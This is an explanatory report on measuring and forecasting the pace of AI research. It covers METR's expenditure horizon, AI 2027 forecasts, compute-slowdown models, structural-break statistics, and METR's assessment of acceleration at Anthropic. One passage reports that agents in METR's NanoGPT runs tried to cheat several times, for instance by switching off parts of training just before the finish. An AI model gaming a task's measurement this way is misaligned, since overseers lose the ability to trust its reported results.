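Surveys ask researchers how much AI helps them, but people judge this badly. METR (2026) has tried to measure AI's contribution directly using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

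METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. An AI model that estimated the effort behind past contributions gave a similar figure. METR then started six agent runs from the March 2026 record and spent up to about $10,000 on each.

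The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports real improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Total human effort on the contest was worth an estimated $250,000. The models tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

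*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats people on a budget of $1,000. It compares the agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach. A second robot of the same height finds nothing left, while a person with a ladder can keep picking. An AI with a longer reach would add another batch of improvements, so each new model could bring a one-off gain without AI ever taking over the research.

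METR's result is evidence that agents from the first half of 2026 could not carry on AI research alone, but it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. NanoGPT is one tiny model, and people had already worked hard on it. METR didn't test the models that came out over the summer, and it measured agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant. Experiments also made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips. METR thinks a better setup would cut the cost but probably not increase the best speed-up.

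### From assumptions to dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used assumptions about feedback to forecast when a superhuman coder will exist, meaning an AI that surpasses the best human programmers. One version of the forecast extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that the forecasters consider sufficient. Another estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and adds time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. In both versions, AI speeds up the remaining research as it improves. The forecasters give ranges for the uncertain inputs, and the model combines them into a distribution of dates.

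The forecast depends heavily on how fast the doublings are assumed to come. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings. At four months each, that is 30 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 22 months. If AI also makes research twice as fast after the fourth doubling, it is 18 months. The data so far hardly distinguish these cases, so the forecasters have to choose largely by judgement.

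titotal, who also found the mistake in the LEAP survey, made this the main complaint of a long critique in 2025. titotal argued that the AI Futures model had very little empirical support, that nothing in the data justified its faster-than-exponential growth, and that its choice of curve was arbitrary. The forecasters had also replaced a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores with their own estimates, and a graph they had publicized didn't show a typical run of their model.

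Daniel Kokotajlo and a co-author of the forecast accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, promised to correct the graph, withdrew one argument for acceleration and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they defended the use of judgement because, for example, the fitted curve for RE-Bench levelled off at a score of 0.5 although known solutions already scored 1.0. They also thought a model limited to what the data could test would omit important factors.

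The evidence favors titotal in this exchange. The forecasters are right that leaving out a possible feedback would be a mistake, but including it isn't evidence for its assumed strength. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers test the core assumptions of influential models like this one, as they do with climate models. Here a critic did so after publication, and some of the conclusions held up better than the method. The revised model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 in the two forecasters' original versions, and it still gave a 25 to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. A user who accepted the other inputs but was very confident that growth wouldn't by itself be faster than exponential would get a chance of more than 10%.

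Nobody can score those probabilities until 2027 is over, and even then one outcome won't settle whether 10% or 40% was the better estimate. Another forecaster reached nearby dates with fewer assumptions, arguing in the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* that if the current pace lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 would have time horizons of about six months. That might be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies and make time horizons grow faster still. By this reasoning, a plan that ends in 2027 could use the recent trend, while one that runs to 2029 would need to allow for a break in it.

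### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

The same method of reasoning from causes can produce much later dates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizons and OpenAI's research computing power both grew exponentially until 2025. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training computing power multiplied by software efficiency. They also assume that software improves only as fast as experiments allow, so that AI labour can't speed it up. If training and experiments grow in step, then:

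growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + r) · growth rate of computing power

Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to training computing power when the software stays the same, and r is again the return to research, with experiments as the only input. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and r represents the indirect effect through better software. If γ and r are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

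Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth. If time horizons double every seven months when computing power grows fourfold a year, they would double every 14 months when computing power grows twofold. The agency with a three-year testing budget would then need to lengthen its hardest tasks from 16 hours to about 95, rather than to about 560.

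Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The software hardly changes within a family, so differences between its models should come from computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power made the horizon nearly three times as long, across a range of about four orders of magnitude. The fit was good, though the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. They inferred most models' horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

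They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending, as the press reported it in September 2025. In that projection, computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

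Harder milestones are delayed more because AI spends longer progressing at the slower rate before reaching them. If the shrinking gains among the largest models are real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

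The weakest assumption is that only experiments limit software progress, because this rules out the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues study. Whitfill, who co-wrote both papers, and his co-authors say their model applies only until such feedback takes hold. The model's dates also depend on one company's plans from 2025. A planner can use the formula with newer figures, but shouldn't treat 2033 as a current forecast.

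### Chips, money, power and politics

So far, the supply of chips shows no sign of a sharp slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing power for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports the same pace, a doubling every seven months, since 2022. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. Training runs can outgrow the total supply only by taking a larger share of it. If they had to slow to the pace of the supply, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen only mildly under the formula, to a little under nine months.

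Money is a harder limit. AI companies have financed much of their spending from investors rather than revenue, so growth in computing power could slow if investors lost confidence, even if the technology kept improving. If a company spending $100 billion a year tripled its spending every year, it would need $24 trillion a year after five years, which is most of the current annual output of the United States. Companies can use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop, but this is slower than the research loop because they have to sell the product and build data centres first.

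According to Redwood Research, current leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would at the length of task they complete half the time, and that share hasn't risen as the models have improved. Redwood therefore disagrees with those who worry that the cost of running AI will rise so fast that long tasks become unaffordable. This evidence is less reassuring for AI research than for ordinary tasks, because the main expense in research may be the experiments the agent orders, as in METR's runs on NanoGPT.

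Power supply and local politics could hold back data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. They also think the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to take political barriers more seriously.

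Unlike a shortage of chips, a short, deliberate pause in training delays progress without slowing it afterwards. If time horizons double every four months and developers stop training for two months, the horizon will be about 30% shorter than it would have been. Once they resume at the old pace, they stay two months behind, though they may catch up by using chips that arrived during the pause. A planner should therefore move the dates back after a short pause but keep the same doubling time. A pause that also stops the construction of data centres or drives away investors would lower the growth rate.

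### When both forces act at once

Knowing that a mechanism exists doesn't show that it is strong or has begun. Much of the evidence for faster AI research concerns effort. Researchers spend more on agents, and Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Slightly more direct evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of AI with its own researchers in choosing what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen faster since October 2025, which is evidence about progress itself but not about its cause.

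Forecasters who considered the question in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without the growth rate tripling, since a fully automated researcher might still have to wait for experiments.

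A planner may also face a speed-up in research and a slowdown in chips together. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, roughly the rates that Whitfill and colleagues found, and that time horizons double every seven months. Suppose also that the growth rate of computing power then halves, while AI doubles the pace of software progress. If researchers need no more experiments than existing chips allow, the doubling time falls to just under six months. But if a shortage of experiments halves the pace of software progress, AI's help only restores the original pace, and the doubling time rises to nine and a half months. After three years the agency would need test tasks of about 1,200 hours in the first case and 220 in the second.

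## How a real change of pace is told from noise

If AI research speeds up or chips run short, planners will first see the effect as one or two unusual values at the end of a data series. Such values also occur by chance. A planner who mistakes chance for a lasting change, or the reverse, will assume the wrong growth rate.

### How much old data to keep

After a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind a series, forecasters usually estimate the growth rate only from data since the break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that this can make forecasts worse. Older data bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer holds, but they also make it less sensitive to chance variation in a few recent values. If the change was small, including older data may bring the estimate closer to the truth.

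The simplest case gives an exact rule. Take a series of m yearly changes, of which the last k came after a break at a known date. Each yearly change is the drift plus an independent shock with standard deviation s, and the drift changed by D at the break. The average of the last k changes has no bias, and its expected squared error is s²/k. The average of all m changes has a smaller variance, s²/m, but m − k of its values come from before the break, which puts it off by D · (m − k)/m. Its expected squared error is therefore

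s²/m + D² · ((m − k)/m)²

This is larger than s²/k, so the recent average is the better estimate, when

|D| > s · √(m / (k(m − k)))

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the averages before and after the break, which is how much that difference typically varies by chance. So a planner choosing between the two averages should drop the old data if the true change exceeds one standard error. For seven yearly changes, roughly the length of METR's record, the threshold is 0.84s with two years of data after the break and 1.08s with one.

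For example, shortening the doubling time from METR's original seven months to four raises the drift by 75%. If yearly noise is about three quarters of the original drift, as in Farmer and Lafond's fastest-improving technologies, the change in drift (D) is about equal to the yearly noise (s). A change of that size is large enough to justify preferring the recent average after two years, but not after one.

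Keeping only part of the old data is sometimes best. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated drift, in units of s², for a seven-year record with a break two years ago.

| True change in drift | Using the last two years | Using the last three years | Using all seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1s | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 2s | 0.50 | 0.78 | 2.18 |

In the table, adding one year from before the break gives a better estimate for a change of 1s than using only the last two years or all seven. Using all seven is riskier than using only the last two, because its expected error grows without limit as the change gets larger, while the expected error from using the last two stays at 0.50.

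According to Pesaran and Timmermann, data from before a break are more useful if the break was small or recent, or if the series became noisier afterwards. The last condition may apply to AI, because METR's newest estimates are its least certain.

If the new pace lasts, someone forecasting ten years ahead should use the same window of past data as someone forecasting two years ahead. Hilton's advice to match the window to the length of the forecast makes sense only if the pace may change again.

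In practice, nobody knows D, so a planner has to estimate it by comparing the averages before and after the supposed break. The standard error of that estimate equals the threshold in the rule. If the pace never changed, luck alone would still produce a difference above the threshold 32% of the time, and a planner who applied the rule to the measured difference would then drop the old data needlessly.

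### Searching for a break

Researchers who test for a break usually set a higher standard, accepting that the pace changed only if luck would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If they know the size of the noise and chose the date in advance, the difference has to exceed about two standard errors. For seven years of data and a break two years ago, that is 1.64s, twice the threshold for preferring the recent average. A change that falls between the two thresholds can therefore be worth acting on even though it fails the test.

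The standard has to be higher still if nobody chose the date in advance. Seven yearly changes can be split in six places, and someone looking for a break will notice the split with the largest difference. If the six comparisons were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test by luck 26% of the time. They overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the six dates corrects for this and raises the required difference to 2.6 standard errors, or 2.2s for a break two years ago.

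Econometricians have more exact methods for testing whether a trend has changed. Gregory Chow's 1960 test requires the date of the possible change to be known in advance. Donald Andrews's 1993 test allows for searching the data for that date, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method estimates the dates of several changes.

With few observations, any test has low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real change. If the drift rose by 1s two years ago, as in the METR example, a test on the seven-year record would detect the change only 22% of the time, even if it were given the correct date of the change. Even an endless record of the new pace would raise that chance only to about 61%, because five earlier years are too few to establish the old pace. Failing to find a significant change in such a short series is therefore weak evidence that the pace stayed the same.

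Breaks are hard to date even in much longer series. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations and looked for breaks with Bai and Perron's method. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the method dated it to observation 62 on average. A forecaster who kept only the data after that estimated date would have used nearly 40 observations, about a third of them from before the break.

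In the simulations, forecasts based only on data after the estimated break generally did well if the break was large. If it was small, averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths worked better than estimating a date. Pesaran and Timmermann also used the estimated date and size of the break to calculate the ideal amount of old data to include. This usually gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping all the old data, because both estimates were poor. The rule derived above is therefore more useful for judging how large a change would have to be than for choosing an exact window.

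### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Developers release dozens of models a year, so a change of pace might be easier to detect from individual models than from seven yearly values. Ho and colleagues tested this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They simulated test scores for a series of models in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, then estimated each model's capability from the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the leading models, joined at the date that gave the best fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a chosen factor.

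With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months if all the models accelerated together. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The change of pace showed up this quickly in the simulation partly because each model's capability varied independently around a steady line, so the errors largely cancelled out across many models. In a random walk, where shocks add up, testing more models in the same year reveals little more about the drift. AI progress probably has both kinds of noise. A testing error affects only one model, but a new training technique can raise the starting point for every later model.

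The simulated models may also have been too uniform. In one of the paper's examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, about a month of progress. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same week, but their scores differ by 0.13 units, nearly three months of progress.

When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant pace, their method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling of the pace, and the method never misses one. A hundred periods would then give ten true alarms and 34 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them.

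The study found a break in the real data at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the study's threshold of 2, but the threshold is arbitrary, and a ratio of 2.01 would have been no more convincing.

These two rates correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months on the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's. The agency with a three-year testing budget would need to lengthen its 16-hour tasks to about 790 hours at the slower rate and to nearly 33,000 at the faster one.

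METR's horizons also began to rise faster in 2024, and Korenblit's two-line fit put the bend early that year. Some of the speedup may come from the uneven part of METR's scale that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large rise in the horizon. The leading models passed through most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. But this unevenness can't explain the bend in Epoch AI's data, which don't use how long tasks take people, or the rapid growth after horizons passed 30 minutes.

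The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, but they came several months after the estimated break. That estimate may be too early, since Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations also tended to date late breaks too early. An earlier improvement may also have contributed.

A planner who missed the break would have made a small error at first. Ho and colleagues extended the September 2024 trend and found that it only slightly underestimated the following year's models. The error would have grown with the length of the plan. After three years, projections from the two rates differ by about one capability unit, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

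### How long economists took to notice

American productivity is a longer test, and economists can compare what forecasters believed at the time with what happened later. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year until 1973, by 1.5% until 1995, and then by about 3% again for roughly a decade. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that the shifts were about as large as the yearly noise, so D was again about equal to s.

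Forecasters took about six years to recognise the full extent of the 1973 slowdown. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report a widely held view that the delay contributed to double-digit inflation by leading policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to keep interest rates too low.

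The 1995 pick-up in productivity growth took about five years to show in the forecasts that Edge and colleagues collected. The table gives the long-run productivity growth estimates, in per cent a year, that forecasters published early in each year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
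| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Much of the early evidence was wrong. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later. But according to CBO, revisions after January 2000 roughly halved the estimated acceleration in total factor productivity in the late 1990s.

More accurate figures would have shortened the delay but not removed it. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that economists revise their estimates of the US productivity trend mainly because later years provide new evidence, and less because statisticians correct old figures.

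The delays were also about as long as the arithmetic of break tests implies. Forecasters had 25 years of data before the 1973 break and 22 before the 1995 break. If growth changed by one standard deviation, the difference between the old and new averages should reach two standard errors after about five years in both cases. Under the rule for the better estimate, a forecaster who knew the date and size of the break would have switched to the new data after only two years. Waiting for statistical proof would therefore have delayed the switch by about three years.

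Edge and colleagues found that a simple formula closely reproduces the forecasts. In this formula, the estimated trend moves 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure each year. After a lasting change, the estimate covers 46% of the distance to the new growth rate in five years and 71% in ten, if the yearly noise averages out. The estimates jumped in 2000 partly because official revisions raised the figures for several past years at once.

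Even in hindsight, the statistical evidence was not overwhelming. Using data up to 2003, Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in productivity growth outside farming. Chance alone would have produced a result that strong about 10% of the time, so it missed the usual 5% standard. Including farming lowered the figure to about 1%. The test was probably less powerful because it looked for a single lasting change, while growth had fallen and then recovered.

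Using more than one series can make a change easier to see. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, concluded that productivity figures alone were insufficient. They added workers' pay and consumer spending per hour worked, which should have the same long-run trend as productivity, and used hours worked to separate that trend from the business cycle. Their model estimates the probability that productivity growth is in a high or a low regime. In their 2006 estimates, the trend was 2.9% a year in the high regime and 1.3% in the low one.

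Kahn and Rich then ran the model using only the data that economists had at the time. They dated the pick-up to 1997 and found a first sign of it within a year and a clear one within two, well before economists agreed about it. However, they already knew about the pick-up when they built the model.

The model did less well on the next change, which was a harder test. From mid-2005 its estimated probability that slow productivity growth had returned began to rise, because pay seemed to be growing slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich put the probability of slow growth below 5% and called the earlier warning a "false alarm". A few months later, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) projected productivity growth of around 2.5% a year for the next decade.

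By then, slow growth had returned. Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, reported that their model now dated the change to 2004, seven years earlier. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), business-sector productivity grew 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% from 2004 to 2015. Over ten years, output per hour rises 28% at 2.5% annual growth but only 14% at 1.33%.

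Kahn and Rich still use the model. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Cline, Kahn and Rich, 2025) found tentative support for another pick-up in productivity growth, with a probability of 41%. It also dates the earlier slowdown to 2005 and reports that the model detected it within about two years. But a policymaker reading Kahn and Rich's published estimate in November 2006 would have concluded that growth was still high.

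### When to depart from the average sooner

A planner can act on weaker data if there is a known reason for the pace to change. For example, if a new technique makes a doubling of the pace as likely as not, an alarm from Epoch AI's method would be correct about 72% of the time, compared with 23% when only one period in ten contains a doubling.

Even when the cause of a change of pace is known, its effect may be temporary. Economists widely credited information technology with the late-1990s productivity boom only after it had happened. By 2007 they understood its role much better, but the boost had faded. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) traces the slowdown to industries that produced information technology or used it heavily, and sees it as a return to normal after a decade of exceptional gains. A planner should therefore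 ask when a cause took effect and how long its effect can last.

Agreement between several series also makes luck a less likely explanation. As with pooled forecasts, this holds only to the extent that their errors are independent. METR's chart and Epoch AI's index cover many of the same models, so comparing them can reveal measurement errors but not whether a few unusually good models mark a lasting change. Adding a very noisy series can make estimates worse. When Kahn and Rich included share prices in their model, its estimates became more erratic, even in hindsight.

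New data are especially valuable because nobody used them to choose the date of the break. If the agency writes down a suspected date now, it can test later results against the old average without correcting for how the date was chosen. The risk of being misled by luck also falls quickly as results accumulate. If the pace has not changed, a new result will differ from the old average by more than one standard error 32% of the time, and a second will do so in the same direction 16% of the time. If the two results are independent, both will happen about 5% of the time.

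New data are even more convincing if they come from conditions in which a temporary effect should have disappeared. Many economists attributed the high productivity growth of the late 1990s to the boom. According to Kahn and Rich, the view that the high growth would last won acceptance only during the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed relatively strong.

By these criteria, planners had good reason by the end of 2025 to stop relying on the average pace from before 2024. Reasoning models were a plausible cause, and the trends in two measures built in different ways had steepened at about the same time. METR's later estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also close to the faster pace, though too imprecise to confirm it on their own. It was less clear how long the faster pace would last, because the switch to reasoning models could have been a one-off gain. Planners have only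 about a year of data from after the possible break of October 2025.

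## Whether AI progress sped up after October 2025

Most of the evidence that AI progress sped up after October 2025 comes from inside one company. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the staff involved had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Forecasters needed five or six years to recognise the changes in American productivity growth in 1973 and 1995, but anyone who plans around AI now has to decide after one year whether progress has sped up.

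### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient training had become, figures on staff and computing power, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

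In return, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing material. METR warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

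The published benchmark trend is therefore the only major part of the case that outsiders can examine closely, and they have to trust METR for the rest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading of the evidence less likely.

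### From benchmark scores to a doubled pace

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's own index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts about METR's chart, dprkay (2026) puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

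The ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 18 points a year and it had just had a poor run, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR lists unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

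The date of the break is also open to question. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it fitted a straight line through the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Opus 4.6, released that February. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. On those data, Anthropic's public models, unlike Mythos, were still following the old trend four months after the supposed break.

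A jump affects a plan differently from a steeper trend. If Mythos gained five months at once and progress then continued at the old rate, a planner should make every date five months earlier but keep the old doubling time. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits them quite well. If METR calculated its interval by assuming the change came in October 2025, the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the date or shape of the change.

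At the time, Mythos looked less exceptional on METR's chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected an 80% time horizon of about six hours if Mythos had made six months of progress in two months, and he called the measurement a key result to watch. METR measured just over three hours for an early version. METR's tasks measure such strong models poorly, so this is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

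The evidence for a steeper trend comes largely from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express gives METR's codenames for three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding the newest models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed.

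The later models count against that argument because they kept improving after Mythos, when the effect of a single jump should have been over. But the three models may not be separate evidence. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same initial training. If so, the unreleased versions add little evidence beyond the public ones.

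METR also analysed the benchmarks in other ways. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the range of results, and the table compares that range with the other estimates.

| Data or method | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, before the newest were added | 1.7 times |
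| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |

Every estimate in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has probably sped up. The size of the speedup is much less certain than the interval around 1.9 suggests. METR's overall judgement is an acceleration of about two times, but its staff would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

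### How much of the speed-up AI explains

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace had doubled, for example, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large role at first, in late 2025. This fits what Anthropic said when it introduced Mythos. The people behind the main advance had told the company that they made it without significant help from the AI models of the time.

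More computing power is the obvious rival explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Fast growth in computing power can explain fast progress, but it can explain an acceleration only if the growth rate also rose. If the computing power used in training quadrupled in each of two years, it would have contributed about the same number of points in both.

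METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas and says it is confident that no such rise caused the acceleration. That answers the objection for training runs, if one trusts METR's reading of figures the public can't see. It also counts against Todd's suggestion in spring, based partly on Mythos's price, that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the model.

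There is a separate way to check the claim about AI, by asking how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through this. Cotra is employed at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI has not accelerated, so software would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, multiplying labour by L multiplies the pace of software progress by only √L. The overall speed-up is then

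(1 − f) + f · √L

where f is the share of earlier progress that came from better software. *My picture of the present in AI*, an estimate from earlier in 2026, suggests a share of perhaps 60 to 80%. At 70%, doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work almost six times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because Anthropic has already spent months using up the easier improvements at a faster rate, so each new one takes more work.

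Estimates of L vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times. In a note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The table applies the formula with a software share of 70%.

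| Evidence | Researchers' speed-up | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering only | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's lower bound | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, earlier in 2026 | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, with Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | 2.7 times |

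Only the informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, show a doubling. METR called them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The other rows are older, though, and staff were using better models in October. Overall, the evidence about labour fits a real acceleration, but it fits a factor of 1.5 about as well as a factor of 2.

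The formula also assumes that AI left the supply of experiments unchanged. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by a language model, summarises a critic's calculation that drops this assumption. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and computing power for experiments a weight of 0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company that can buy more chips at a constant price should also give them K times as many experiments. Computing power then accounts for 45% of the improvement. Splitting METR's figure of 80% in this proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing power, and leaves 20% unexplained.

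METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use of chips. METR did report seeing no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months, as one would expect if Anthropic could easily increase it. But the assumption of a constant price is doubtful, because chips for experiments have to be bought or taken from training and serving customers. If each doubling of computing power makes further chips about 2.5 times as expensive, the same calculation attributes the full 80% to AI.

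Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, taking away the AI would remove both the gain from better AI and the gain from more experiments. A planner still needs to separate the two, because the gain from better AI could continue with a fixed number of chips, while the gain from more experiments lasts only as long as Anthropic can keep buying chips or diverting them from other work.

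### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 resembles one at OpenAI a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts begun in 2024, separates the public ECI scores by developer. The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their scores also began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, which allowed Anthropic to catch up.

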